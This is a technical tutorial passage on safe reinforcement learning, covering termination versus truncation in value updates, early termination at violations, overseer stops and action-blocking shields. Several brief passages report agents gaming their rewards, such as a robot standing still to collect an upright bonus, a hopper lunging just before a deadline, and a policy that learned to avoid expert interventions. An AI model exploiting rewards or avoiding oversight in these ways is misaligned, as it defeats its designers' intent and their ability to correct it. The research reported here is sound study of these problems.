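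In the other task, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, with a reward for staying upright and a penalty of 500 for falling. Higher temperatures again made it more robust but slowed its gait. At these temperatures, the robot sometimes learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

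## Ending training episodes at a violation

Ending an episode at a violation can reduce an agent's total reward even without a penalty, because the agent earns nothing afterward. But training episodes also end for reasons unrelated to the task, usually because a time limit runs out. A learning algorithm has to treat the two cases differently, or it can assign a crash the same value as a safe run.

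### How an ending enters the update

Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value v(s) of each state, which is the expected discounted reward from s onwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves v(s) towards the target

r + γ × v(s′).

Bootstrapping means using the estimate v(s′) in place of rewards the agent has not yet received. If s′ is terminal, the target is just r, because an absorbing state with zero reward has value 0.

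A time limit is usually not part of the task. A patrol robot may restart every 1,000 steps in training to see more starting positions, although the deployed robot will keep patrolling. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argue that the algorithm should keep bootstrapping at such a limit, since the agent could have gone on earning reward.

Suppose the patrol robot receives a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99. If it never crashes, every state has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

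| Last step of the episode | Correct target | Target if the algorithm confuses the two endings |
|---|---|---|
| time limit | 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 | 1 |
| crash | 1 | 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 |

Treating a time limit as terminal makes the estimated values of safe states too low. If the robot doesn't observe how much time is left and the limit is 100 steps, about one update in 100 has a target of 1. The estimate then satisfies v = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × v, so it settles at about 50 instead of 100. With a limit of 1,000 steps, it settles at about 91. The 100-step limit is equivalent to lowering the discount factor to 0.98, so the robot also gives less weight to crashes in the distant future.

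If training treats a crash as a time limit, no step starts from the crash state, so no update ever corrects that state's value. This is harmless if the algorithm stores values in a table that starts at 0. But a neural network estimates the values of unfamiliar states from similar ones, and a robot that has just crashed may look much like one that is about to crash. The network may then assign the crash state a value close to 100.

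Many algorithms add up rewards over several steps before they bootstrap. *rl-triton* (2026), a software library for these calculations, stops the sum when an episode ends, then adds zero if the episode reached a terminal state or an estimated value if it reached a time limit. That estimate has to be for the last state of the old episode, but training software often resets the environment immediately, so the next state it returns belongs to a new episode.

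Pardo and colleagues tested the correction with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. After training in episodes of 200 steps, a simulated one-legged robot could hop for at least a million steps. In a separate grid task, an agent learned from a store of past steps. Enlarging the store made learning much worse, but its size hardly mattered once the researchers added bootstrapping at the time limit. The old steps had recorded time-outs caused by earlier policies, which misled the agent once its behaviour had changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between the two endings the most consequential implementation detail in the field.

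*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids bootstrapping by running each episode past its limit until the missing reward is negligible. For the patrol robot, keeping the error below 1 takes 459 extra steps.

When a deadline is part of the task, reaching it is terminal, so the agent needs to observe the time left. In one test by Pardo and colleagues, a car has to reach an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue moves it forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8, but causes a collision with probability 0.1. An agent that observed the time left adapted its risk-taking to it, while an agent without that information learned a fixed choice for each position.

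With a 300-step deadline, the hopping robot learned to use the clock to throw itself forward just before the end. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but the episode ended with no violation recorded, as it does when the delivery robot is still sliding at a two-step deadline.

### One flag for two outcomes

Gymnasium is a standard interface between learning programs and simulated environments. Its predecessor, Gym, originally reported every ending with a single flag, "done". According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, many programs treated every "done" as terminal. In July 2022, three of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial", on a popular deep learning version of Q-learning, contained this mistake. Version 0.26 replaced the flag with two, "terminated" for a terminal state and "truncated" for an outside interruption. The developers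 rejected designs that would have let old code run unchanged, because its users would never have noticed the error. The correct target is now

r + γ × (1 − terminated) × v(s′).

Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* gives "task success, task failure, robot falling down" as examples of termination, so "terminated" covers both accepting and non-accepting terminal states. This is enough for the update, because the agent receives no reward after either ending and any difference between them is in the last reward. But the flag is useless as a measure of safety. In the delivery example, every run terminates on both the short road and the careful long road, although the short road causes five times as many crashes.

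The documentation also lists a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation. Farama Foundation explains that such a boundary is usually a physical restriction and not part of the task. But for a delivery robot that must stay on the road, leaving the road is the violation. Flagging this exit as "truncated" would credit the robot with rewards it can no longer earn.

The designer should therefore log the outcome separately. UniROS's *Source code for realros.wrappers.time_limit_wrapper* adds two entries, "time_limit_reached" and "is_success". A crash and an unfinished delivery would both count as unsuccessful, so a safety log needs another entry for violations. The log should also record the final state, to show whether a run stopped in a bad state such as the slide b.

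| How the delivery episode ended | Terminated | Truncated | Future value in the target | Outcome to log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delivery | yes | no | none | accepted |
| crash | yes | no | none | violated |
| training time limit at the depot | no | yes | γ × v(s0) | undecided |
| training time limit in the slide | no | yes | γ × v(b) | undecided, in a bad state |

Both flags can be true at once. The UniROS code sets "truncated" whenever the step limit is reached, even if the robot crashes on that step. A logging program that checks "truncated" first would record this crash as a time-out.

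### Stopping at the first violation

Some methods teach safety by ending a training episode when the agent violates a constraint. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) starts from a constrained MDP in which each episode has a cost budget. When the total cost exceeds the budget, the episode moves to a new absorbing state and the agent receives a termination reward, r_e. The result is an ordinary MDP that any standard algorithm can handle.

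The paper proves that if r_e is low enough, the best policy in this MDP is also the best policy in the constrained one. Policies that stay within the budget earn the same in both, and a low r_e makes every other policy worse. The proof assumes a system without randomness. In the delivery example, a very low r_e has the same drawback as a very large penalty.

Early termination can also speed up learning, because the agent doesn't explore beyond the violation. Sun and colleagues measure this by regret, the reward an agent loses while it learns. If 400 of 1,000 states are forbidden and the agent can't leave them, merging them into one state reduces the worst-case regret by a factor of about 1.7.

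When a violation ends the episode, an agent surrounded by hazards rarely gets far from its starting point, so it has to act in places it has hardly seen. Sun and colleagues address this problem with a recurrent network that summarises recent steps for the policy and the value estimate. In a maze with lava, their method succeeded in 10 of 10 trials at the easy level and 8 of 10 at the hard one. TD3, the algorithm it builds on, succeeded in 2 of 10 at each level. Two standard methods for constrained MDPs succeeded in at most 4 of 10 at the easy level and 1 of 10 at the hard one.

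They also tried three tasks that allowed some cost, but ended each episode at the first cost instead of tracking the budget. In a car navigation task, this stricter rule led to lower costs and higher rewards than including the remaining budget in the state. The rule can't work for tasks that are impossible to complete without some cost.

The pseudocode in the paper adds a future value after every step, including the one that ends the episode. Anyone who implements it literally will treat violations like time limits. According to the Farama Foundation, pseudocode for reinforcement learning often omits the terminal case.

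### Stops by human overseers

Sometimes nobody has written the safety rule down, but a person stops the agent when its behaviour becomes unacceptable. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model a passenger who can end a ride in an autonomous car. Each action has a cost that the agent can't see, and the passenger stops the ride at each step with probability

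1 / (1 + exp(b − total cost so far)),

where b sets the passenger's patience. Suppose b = 4 and every uncomfortable manoeuvre costs 1. The probability of a stop is about 0.018 per step at first, 0.12 after two such manoeuvres and 0.5 after four.

The agent learns the costs from the stops and from every step at which the passenger did not intervene. It trains three cost networks and uses the lowest estimate, so it doesn't avoid a manoeuvre on little evidence. The state includes the estimated total cost, because the same road position is riskier with an irritated passenger. The estimated probability of continuing replaces the fixed discount factor. After two uncomfortable manoeuvres, the agent multiplies future value by 0.88, even if the passenger has not stopped the ride.

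In a driving game, the agent earned reward for overtaking, and a simulated passenger disliked it when the agent collected coins. The method scored 8.7, compared with 5.9 for the best alternative, a standard algorithm with a penalty for each stop. In its text, the paper reports that the method doubled the best alternative's reward, but the increase from 5.9 to 8.7 is 47%.

For a second test, five people marked the points at which they would have stopped a ride, and a model trained on their 512 stops simulated the passenger. The method scored 8.3 against 7.4, a small difference given standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.7 over five runs. Subtracting the estimated costs from the reward as well raised the score to 11.8. Without the changing discount factor, the score fell from 8.3 to 5.9. These scores measure only reward, not how often the passenger intervened. Training took 67% longer than with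 the standard algorithm.

An overseer's stop can be treated as a truncation instead of a terminal state. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could halt a policy during fine-tuning. When the researchers marked these stops as terminal, the policy learned to avoid them above all else and its success rate collapsed. This happened even with the additional fine-tuning reward set to zero, because a stop still cut off all later reward. They therefore marked stops as truncations. The agent then loses no future value when it is stopped, so any discouragement has to come from the reward.

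### Ending with a probability

A walking robot can break dozens of small rules at once, for example by using too much torque in a joint. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, which stands for "Constraints as Terminations", make the probability of termination depend on the size of the violation. For each constraint, they divide the current violation by a running average of the largest recent ones, cap the result at 1 and multiply it by a maximum probability. The highest value over all constraints is the termination probability δ, and the target becomes

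(1 − δ) × (r + γ × v(s′)).

A violation shrinks only the agent's estimate of its future reward, without restarting the simulation. With a reward of 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and v(s′) = 100, the target is 100 without a violation. A violation half as large as the recent maximum, under a constraint with a maximum probability of 0.25, gives δ = 0.125 and lowers the target to 87.5. An agent that committed this violation at every step would have a value of only about 6.5.

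The method requires only small changes to existing code, which must multiply the reward by 1 − δ and use δ in place of the termination flag. Rewards must also never be negative, because an agent with negative rewards would benefit from termination. *SoloParkour* (2024), a follow-up on agile walking, therefore adds 0.5 to the reward at every step and raises any negative total to zero.

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms. The maximum probability of ending the episode was 1 for knee or body collisions and excessive foot forces. For most other constraints, it rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot could explore first.

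| Method, on flat ground in simulation | Reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O, a method for constrained MDPs | 593.2 | 8% |
| termination at any violation | 0 | – |
| maximum probability of 1 for every constraint | 0 | – |

The last two methods probably failed because an untrained robot always breaks some constraint, so it never receives any reward to learn from. The test of ending episodes at any violation used Sun and colleagues' termination rule but not their recurrent network, so it doesn't show that their full method would fail.

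A real robot trained with CaT crossed stairs, a slope and a high platform in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. With a version of CaT that also expressed the walking task as a constraint, the robot succeeded in 90.6% of attempts but exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time.

CaT discourages violations but does not rule them out. In the example with δ = 0.125, breaking the constraint once is worthwhile if it earns more than 14.3 in extra reward. The scale of δ depends on recent violations, so the same excess torque leads to a higher termination probability as the robot improves. This means δ is not a fixed measure of danger. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) describes this as an advantage because the signal stays informative as violations shrink.

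Using the highest value also means a robot already breaking one constraint receives no extra penalty for smaller violations of others, as *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out. The paper on capturing targets presents the same property as an advantage, because designers can add constraints without retuning the rest. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds the violations and multiplies future value by exp(−λ × total violation), where λ sets the strictness. If one violation reduces future value by 10%, two equal ones reduce it by 19%.

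Shrinking future reward can also weaken the signal from success. If a spacecraft has δ = 0.1 on each of the 20 steps before it docks, then at the start of the approach the reward for docking has only 0.9^20 ≈ 12% of its normal weight. *SCoCaT* (2026) therefore adds a separate success signal that violations do not shrink. The agent estimates the benefit of its actions twice, once for reward with the CaT terminations and once for success without them.

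### Absorbing states in imitation learning

An agent that learns from demonstrations may have no reward function. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert, and the agent gets more reward the more its steps resemble the expert's. The discriminator only scores steps within an episode, so the reward after the episode ends is implicitly 0.

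*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal et al., 2018) shows that assigning zero reward after an episode ends biases the agent. A common reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output. It is never negative, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode. With log D, which is never positive, the agent gains by ending the episode, even by committing a violation.

In their example, the expert moves from s1 to s2 and then to the goal. The agent can instead go back from s2 to s1 once before finishing. A fully trained discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the move from s1 to s2, D = 2/3 for the final move and D = 0 for the move back. With γ = 0.99 and natural logarithms, the expert's path earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78, while the detour earns 2.44, so the agent prefers the detour.

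Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by adding two steps to every training episode that reaches a terminal state, one into an absorbing state and one from that state back to itself. They mark the absorbing state by setting an extra input to 1 and all other inputs to 0. The discriminator can then learn a reward for having finished. If this reward were 0.69 per step and the other rewards stayed the same, the expert's path would be worth 69.7 and the detour 69.0.

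Experiments confirmed that the bias can be large. With a discriminator that always output 0.5, the hopping robot reached about a third of the expert's score, because the constant positive reward was enough to teach it to stay upright. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push blocks quickly, the same reward formula failed completely with 600 demonstrations, while the corrected method learned quickly.

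The correction has a weakness when episodes can end in different ways. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that only some terminal states may mean the agent completed the task. Since all terminal states lead to the same absorbing state, a delivery robot could crash and still earn the reward for finishing. Giving the discriminator separate inputs for accepting and non-accepting endings should solve this. If the expert never crashed, the discriminator would learn that the non-accepting ending is not expert behaviour.

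### What the agent never learns about recovery

Sun and colleagues see no need for an agent to learn what to do after a violation, because an ideal policy never commits one. This is reasonable for the delivery robot, which can't continue after a crash. But a robot that brushes against a wall has to carry on, and it can't learn how from episodes that end at first contact. *ReBound* (2026), which proposes learning to drive without resets, shows that when episodes end at collisions, the agent estimates only the reward up to the first collision, so its estimate is the same whether the car could drive on afterwards or would be stuck.

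Even if the simulation continues after a violation, a robot can't learn to end violations sooner when they all have δ = 1. Suppose the robot is breaking a constraint and can end the violation either immediately or after one more step. With δ = 1, both choices have a target of 0. With δ = 0.25, a reward of 1 per step and a value of 100 outside the violation, ending it immediately has a target of 75 and waiting one step has a target of about 56. Chane-Sane and colleagues give this as a reason for using probabilities between 0 and 1.

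An agent can still learn to recover from danger before a violation if the episode doesn't end too early. If the designer ends delivery episodes at the slide b instead of the crash c, each failed run is one step shorter. This does no harm if every slide leads to a crash. But if braking during a slide would save the robot 1% of the time, the robot could never learn to brake.

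## Shields that exclude every violation

An agent that learns from penalties or early endings usually has to commit violations before it learns to avoid them. A classical shield prevents them from the start. It checks each action against a model of the environment and allows only those after which the agent can still avoid every violation with certainty. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), researchers first built shields for reactive systems (programs that respond continuously to inputs) and later adapted them to learning agents.

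### Building a shield by solving a game

The procedure of Alshiekh and colleagues needs a safety automaton, which tracks whether the agent has broken the rule, and an abstraction of the environment, which is a coarse finite model of what can happen after each action. The abstraction has no probabilities. It must include everything the real environment can do, and it may also include events that never happen. The designer can leave out whatever has no effect on safety. For a delivery drone, Koenighofer and colleagues give the temperature and the drone's destination as examples.

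Alshiekh and colleagues' main example is a valve controller for a 100-litre hot water tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save heating energy, but the shield can ignore that goal.

The procedure has four steps:

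1. Pair every automaton state with every abstraction state. The tank has six valve conditions and 100 water levels, which gives 600 pairs. One more state represents a broken rule and another represents behaviour that the abstraction excludes, for a total of 602.
2. Treat the result as a game between two players. The environment player picks the next observation, such as the new water level, and the system player picks the action. The system player wins if the rule is never broken. It also wins if the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, since the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction.
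3. Find the winning region, the set of states from which the system player can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. A backward search from the violation states finds this region in the same way as the first pass of the earlier search for bad states. It takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.
4. In each winning state, allow exactly those actions that lead to another winning state whatever the environment does.

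The finished tank shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. From 93 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow would bring the tank to 99. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the valve must stay closed for three seconds once it closes, and the tank could lose 3 litres in that time.

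In the delivery example, the environment player chooses the outcome of each random step. The winning region is the set Z from the earlier graph search, which contains s0, s1 and g, so the shield is:

| State | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| s0, the depot | wait, long | short |
| s1, partway along the long road | back | careful |
| g, parcel delivered | any action | none |

With this shield, the robot never crashes, but it also never delivers, because it can only wait at the depot or drive back and forth between the depot and s1. Like the graph search, the game does not depend on the size of the probabilities, so the shield would block the short road even if that road caused a slide only once in a million runs.

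### Why checking one step is enough

Every winning state has at least one action whose outcomes are all winning, and the shield allows only such actions. A run that starts in the winning region therefore stays there, and the agent always has an allowed action. Since the region contains no violation, the run never breaks the rule. At run time the shield only has to look up the current state, because the backward search has already accounted for later steps.

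The shield also never interferes with a policy whose violation probability is already 0, a property that Heck and colleagues call maximal permissiveness. Suppose a policy takes a blocked action in some state it can reach. At least one outcome of that action lies outside the winning region, and from there the environment player can force a violation in finitely many moves. Each of those moves has a positive probability in the MDP, so the policy's violation probability is also positive.

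This argument assumes that the game contains exactly the transitions of the real environment. For a coarser abstraction, Alshiekh and colleagues prove only that each blocked action is risky in some environment that fits the abstraction and the observations so far. The real environment may be less dangerous. If the tank's inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, the agent could safely open the valve at 94 litres, since the level would rise to at most 98.5 litres, but the shield would still block the action.

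An abstraction that leaves out something dangerous is worse. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres per second, the shield would allow the valve to be opened at 93 litres, which could bring the total to 102. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield keeps the agent out of states marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system identifies an object correctly.

### Lists of allowed actions and corrected actions

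A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of allowed actions. At the depot, the list would be "wait" and "long". A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. If the agent picks "short", the shield might send the robot down the long road instead.

A pre-shield leaves the final choice to the agent. It is easy to add to PPO and deep Q-learning, which have "masked" versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield also works with an already trained policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

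Heck and colleagues show how to convert between pre-shields and post-shields. The choices that a post-shield leaves unchanged form the list for a pre-shield. A post-shield built from a pre-shield passes every choice on the list and restricts any other choice to safe actions. If the policy chooses at random, the shield sets the probability of each unsafe action to 0 and rescales the rest. For example, if "short" is unsafe and the robot picks "short" with probability 0.6, "wait" with 0.1 and "long" with 0.3, the shield changes these to 0, 0.25 and 0.75.

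After a correction, the agent has to know which action it took. If the shield replaces "short" with "long", the step cost and the arrival in s1 result from "long", so the agent should update its estimate for "long". Koenighofer and colleagues warn that a post-shield can otherwise disrupt the association between actions and rewards.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to assign a reward to the rejected action. The agent can record a punishment for "short", which teaches it to avoid the icy road without ever sliding on it. Or it can give "short" the same reward as the action that replaced it. "Short" then looks as good as "long", and the agent may keep choosing it indefinitely. This is harmless while the shield is active, but without the shield the robot would take the icy road. The punishment doesn't guarantee a safe final policy either, so the shield has to stay on after training in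 both cases.

An agent can also submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe one and substitutes another action only if all of them are unsafe. If the agent ranks three actions and the shield rejects them all, the agent can update four estimates in one step, three for the rejected actions and one for the substitute.

Learning algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs still converge with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. This holds only if the shield corrects actions by a fixed rule and the agent observes the shield's state as well as the environment's. If the tank agent couldn't observe the shield's state, it might try to close the valve twice at the same water level and succeed only once, without seeing that the three-second timer caused the different results.

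### Experiments with shielded learners

Alshiekh and colleagues tested post-shields on several small tasks. The computer built each shield within seconds:

| Task | Time to build the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|
| robot in a 9 × 9 grid with walls and bombs | 2 s | no violations, and faster learning than without a shield |
| robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | 0.6 s | no violations |
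| car driving around a block | 2 s | no crashes, while the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
| water tank | under 1 s | the best policy, reached much sooner than without a shield |
| maze with a ghost, as in Pac-Man | under 7 s | the agent cleared the maze from the first episode |

In the 9 × 9 grid, an unshielded agent that received a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the shielded agent's reward. In the 15 × 9 grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment for rejected ones found the best path. Agents that named a single action or received punishments found a worse path.

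A shield speeds up learning most when avoiding danger is the hard part of the task, as in the maze with the ghost. In the longer version of their paper, Alshiekh and colleagues also shielded an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game. The shield made the agent obey two rules about when to surface, but did not change its learning performance.

Koenighofer and colleagues ran two simulations of a delivery drone whose shield gave it a list of allowed actions. In the first, the shield treated a second drone as an opponent trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never violated the safety rule and reached a reward similar to the unshielded agent's in a fraction of the time. In the second, wind pushed the drone off course with a probability of 5%. A shield that allowed no risk within 20 steps forced the drone to fly all the way around a building, and its final reward was lower than with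 shields that allowed a small risk.

### Shields that keep the goal reachable

A shield that only prevents violations may let the agent get stuck. Suppose the depot had another exit, into a yard whose gate locks behind the robot. The shield would let the robot enter because it could stay there forever without crashing, but the robot could then never deliver the parcel.

A reach-avoid shield blocks this exit as well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) uses the absolute form of a reach-avoid specification, which requires the agent to reach the goal with probability 1 and enter a forbidden state with probability 0. The shield keeps the agent in states from which some policy achieves both.

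From some states, the agent can reach the goal without risking a violation. When the agent can see its current state, a designer can find these states by repeating two steps until nothing changes. The first step blocks every action that could lead to a forbidden or discarded state. The second discards every state that no longer has a path to the goal.

In the original delivery example, the first round blocks every action in the slide state b, because they all lead to the crash state c. This leaves b with no path to g, so the designer discards it. The second round blocks "short" and "careful", which could lead to b. Now neither the depot nor s1 has a path to g, so the designer discards both. No policy from the depot satisfies the absolute specification, so the robot has no reach-avoid shield. This agrees with the earlier result that the robot can deliver with probability at most 0.98. Koenighofer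 and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirement in such cases, for instance by permitting a small violation probability.

Suppose instead that careful driving never caused a slide. The reach-avoid shield would then allow "wait", "long", "back" and "careful" and block only "short". But the robot could still wait at the depot forever, because waiting never makes the goal unreachable. Carr and colleagues therefore add a fairness assumption. A policy is fair if, in every state it visits infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. Every fair policy that obeys the shield reaches the goal with probability 1. A policy that gives every allowed action a fixed positive probability is fair.

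Fairness sets no limit on how long the agent takes. If the robot chooses between its two allowed actions with equal probability in each state, it delivers after 6 steps on average. If it picks "wait" and "back" 95% of the time, it is still fair but needs 420 steps on average. A designer who needs a limit can include a deadline in the specification.

The assumption can also fail after training. Many agents explore at random while they learn and then always take the action they rate highest. If that action is "wait" at the depot, the policy is no longer fair. The shield still prevents crashes, but delivery is no longer certain. A shield could force the robot to leave, but Koenighofer and colleagues note that it is hard to decide when, because the agent might have left on its own a little later.

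### When the agent cannot see its state

The shields described so far depend on knowing the current state. A robot with poor sensors may receive the same observation in several states, which researchers model with a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Carr and colleagues handle this by tracking the set of states the agent could be in, called the belief support. After each action and observation, the new set contains every state that the agent could have reached from the old set and that could produce the observation. For example, if a robot in room 3 or 4 drives one room west, it must be in room 2 or 3. If it then senses a wall that only room 2 has, it is in room 2.

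The shield doesn't need the probability of each of these states. The specification only requires probabilities of 0 and 1, so whether a policy satisfies it depends only on which states are possible.

The shield has to evaluate the set of possible states as a whole. Suppose "left" is the only safe action in one state and "right" is the only safe action in another. Both states are safe if the agent can tell them apart. Otherwise, no action is safe in both, so the shield has to prevent this uncertainty from arising. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states, from 1,023 for a model with 10 states to over a million for 20.

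The shield also needs only a partial model, which lists the possible transitions without their probabilities. For a shield that only avoids forbidden states, the model may include extra transitions, since these only make the shield more cautious. For a reach-avoid shield the transitions must match exactly, because the planned route to the goal might otherwise use a transition that doesn't exist. (One sentence in the paper states the condition for avoid shields the wrong way round, but the formal definition is correct.)

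Carr and colleagues tested these shields on six grid tasks, such as crossing a field of traps or escaping from a faster robot. They counted violations across 5,000 episodes, with at most one per episode, and averaged the counts over the tasks. The agents in this comparison used REINFORCE, a basic policy-learning algorithm:

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
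| no shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| shield | 0 | 0 |
| shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The last two settings tested whether an agent can learn safe behaviour from a shield and then act safely without it. In one, the shield was removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes. If all 1,867 violations happened afterwards, the agent committed one in about 47% of the remaining episodes, so it had relied on the shield instead of learning to avoid danger. In the other, the shield acted with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0, so the agent experienced the consequences of some unsafe actions while the shield still blocked most of them. This almost eliminated violations, but no longer guaranteed that none would occur.

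Shields also helped agents find rare rewards. In the trap task, an unshielded agent that acted at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47. In the task with the faster robot, a random agent reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. The episodes had a limit of 100 steps, and the fairness guarantee doesn't ensure success within any fixed time. Giving an unshielded agent the belief support as an extra input sped up learning, but the agent still committed violations.

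### Building a large shield from smaller ones

Because the number of sets grows so quickly, software can build such shields only for fairly small models. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and build a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just beyond its border, which it treats as absorbing because another part's shield covers what happens there. If a part doesn't contain the goal, its substitute goal is to reach a neighbouring part that leads towards the real goal. At run time, the agent may take an action only if all the local shields allow it.

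They prove that no sequence of allowed actions enters a forbidden state, but not that an allowed action always exists. Suppose a designer divides the delivery example into one part with s0, s1 and g and another with b and c, and uses shields that only avoid c. The first shield treats b as a harmless exit and allows "short". The second then blocks every action in b, but the robot keeps sliding. The designer therefore has to check that each local shield has a safe action in every state where the agent can enter that shield's part.

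Dividing the model saved a great deal of time on larger tasks. The computer stopped any calculation that took more than 100,000 seconds:

| Task | States in the full model | Time for one shield | Time for local shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| traps, 6 × 6 grid | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| traps, 16 × 16 grid | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| traps, 20 × 20 grid | 401 | stopped | 1,605 s |
| interception, 10 × 10 grid | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
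| interception, 16 × 16 grid | 49,235 | stopped | 4,601 s |

The paper claims an improvement of two orders of magnitude in the size of environments that a shield can cover, but the listed sizes support only about a fivefold increase. The largest full model that a single shield covered had 10,368 states, and the largest listed model that local shields covered had 49,235. For one larger task, the computer couldn't determine the size of the full model in time.

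Agents with local shields committed no violations. They completed the task in 75% of runs during learning, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for unshielded agents. After learning, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95% of runs and unshielded agents in 40%. The violation counts for unshielded agents, 3,153 and 1,023, are identical to those in the 2023 paper even though the new study used four tasks instead of six, so they were probably carried over. The researchers divided each model by hand and suggest automating this by looking for groups of states with few transitions between them.

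### Shields that people can inspect

Most shields are large tables that list the allowed actions in each state. A person can look up whether the shield blocks an action but can't see why. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) explains the table through three kinds of tree, each more specific than the one before.

The first is a decision tree, which sorts states into four classes by simple criteria, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. When no risk is permitted, a state is safe if every action is allowed and critical if only some are. It is dangerous if every action carries risk but no violation has happened yet, and unsafe if a violation has happened. In the delivery example, g is safe, the depot and s1 are critical, b is dangerous and c is unsafe.

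The second tree shows which actions the shield allows in a group of similar states. The third shows what could happen after a blocked action even if the agent then behaved as safely as possible. For "short", it would show the path from the depot to the slide and then to the crash.

In one illustration, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second shows that braking is the only safe action at distances below 5 metres. The third shows that if the car keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 after one step, and from there even braking can't prevent a collision.

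The trees are much smaller than the tables. For a simulated three-lane motorway where the car could change speed and no risk was permitted, the table had 232,216 entries, and a single decision tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. The first tree in the new method had 57 nodes, and trees of the second kind averaged about 45. Building the shield took 50 seconds. When the car's speed was fixed, the advantage over a single tree almost disappeared, with 17 nodes in the first tree and 18 in the single one.

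The first tree classifies every state exactly as the underlying risk calculation does, so its smaller size doesn't come from approximation. The size does depend partly on questions the designer supplies, such as how far away the nearest vehicle in the same lane is. Rieder and colleagues measure how understandable an explanation is only by the number of nodes in its tree, and leave a study with human users to future work.

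## Shields that allow a limited probability of violation

A classical shield prevents the delivery robot from ever delivering, even though careful driving on the long road would meet a safety threshold of ν = 0.05. A shield for this specification has to allow some risky actions and block others. This is difficult because the threshold limits the violation probability of a whole policy, while a shield allows or blocks one action at a time.

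### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a simple rule, now called the δ-shield. For each action in a state, a model checker computes the lowest violation probability that the agent can still achieve after taking it. The shield allows an action if

δ × (the action's probability) ≤ (the safest action's probability),

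where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, with δ = 0.5 it also allows actions up to twice as dangerous, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. The safest action always passes, so the agent is never left without a choice.

If the delivery robot could neither wait nor drive back, the long road would be the safest choice at the depot, with a violation probability of 0.02. The short road's violation probability of 0.1 is five times as high, so the shield would allow it only if δ is at most 0.2.

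In the actual example the robot can wait at the depot, so the safest action there has a violation probability of 0. Any positive δ multiplied by 0.1 is more than 0, so the shield blocks "short". In s1 it blocks "careful" for the same reason, because "back" carries no risk. The δ-shield therefore blocks the same actions as the classical shield, and the robot never delivers. A looser safety threshold ν doesn't help, because the rule doesn't use ν. With ν = 0.1, every policy meets the threshold, but the δ-shield still blocks both roads.

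The rule can be too lenient in dangerous states. If the safest action has a violation probability of 0.5, a shield with δ = 0.5 also allows an action that is certain to lead to a violation.

The rule also does not limit the total risk of a run. Heck and colleagues show this with a three-stage model. In each of the first two stages, the agent chooses between an action with no immediate risk and one that fails with probability 0.1. The last stage fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. The violation probability is 0.1 if the agent takes no optional risk, 0.19 if it takes one and 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 if it takes both. With ν = 0.2, the agent may take one of the risks but not both.

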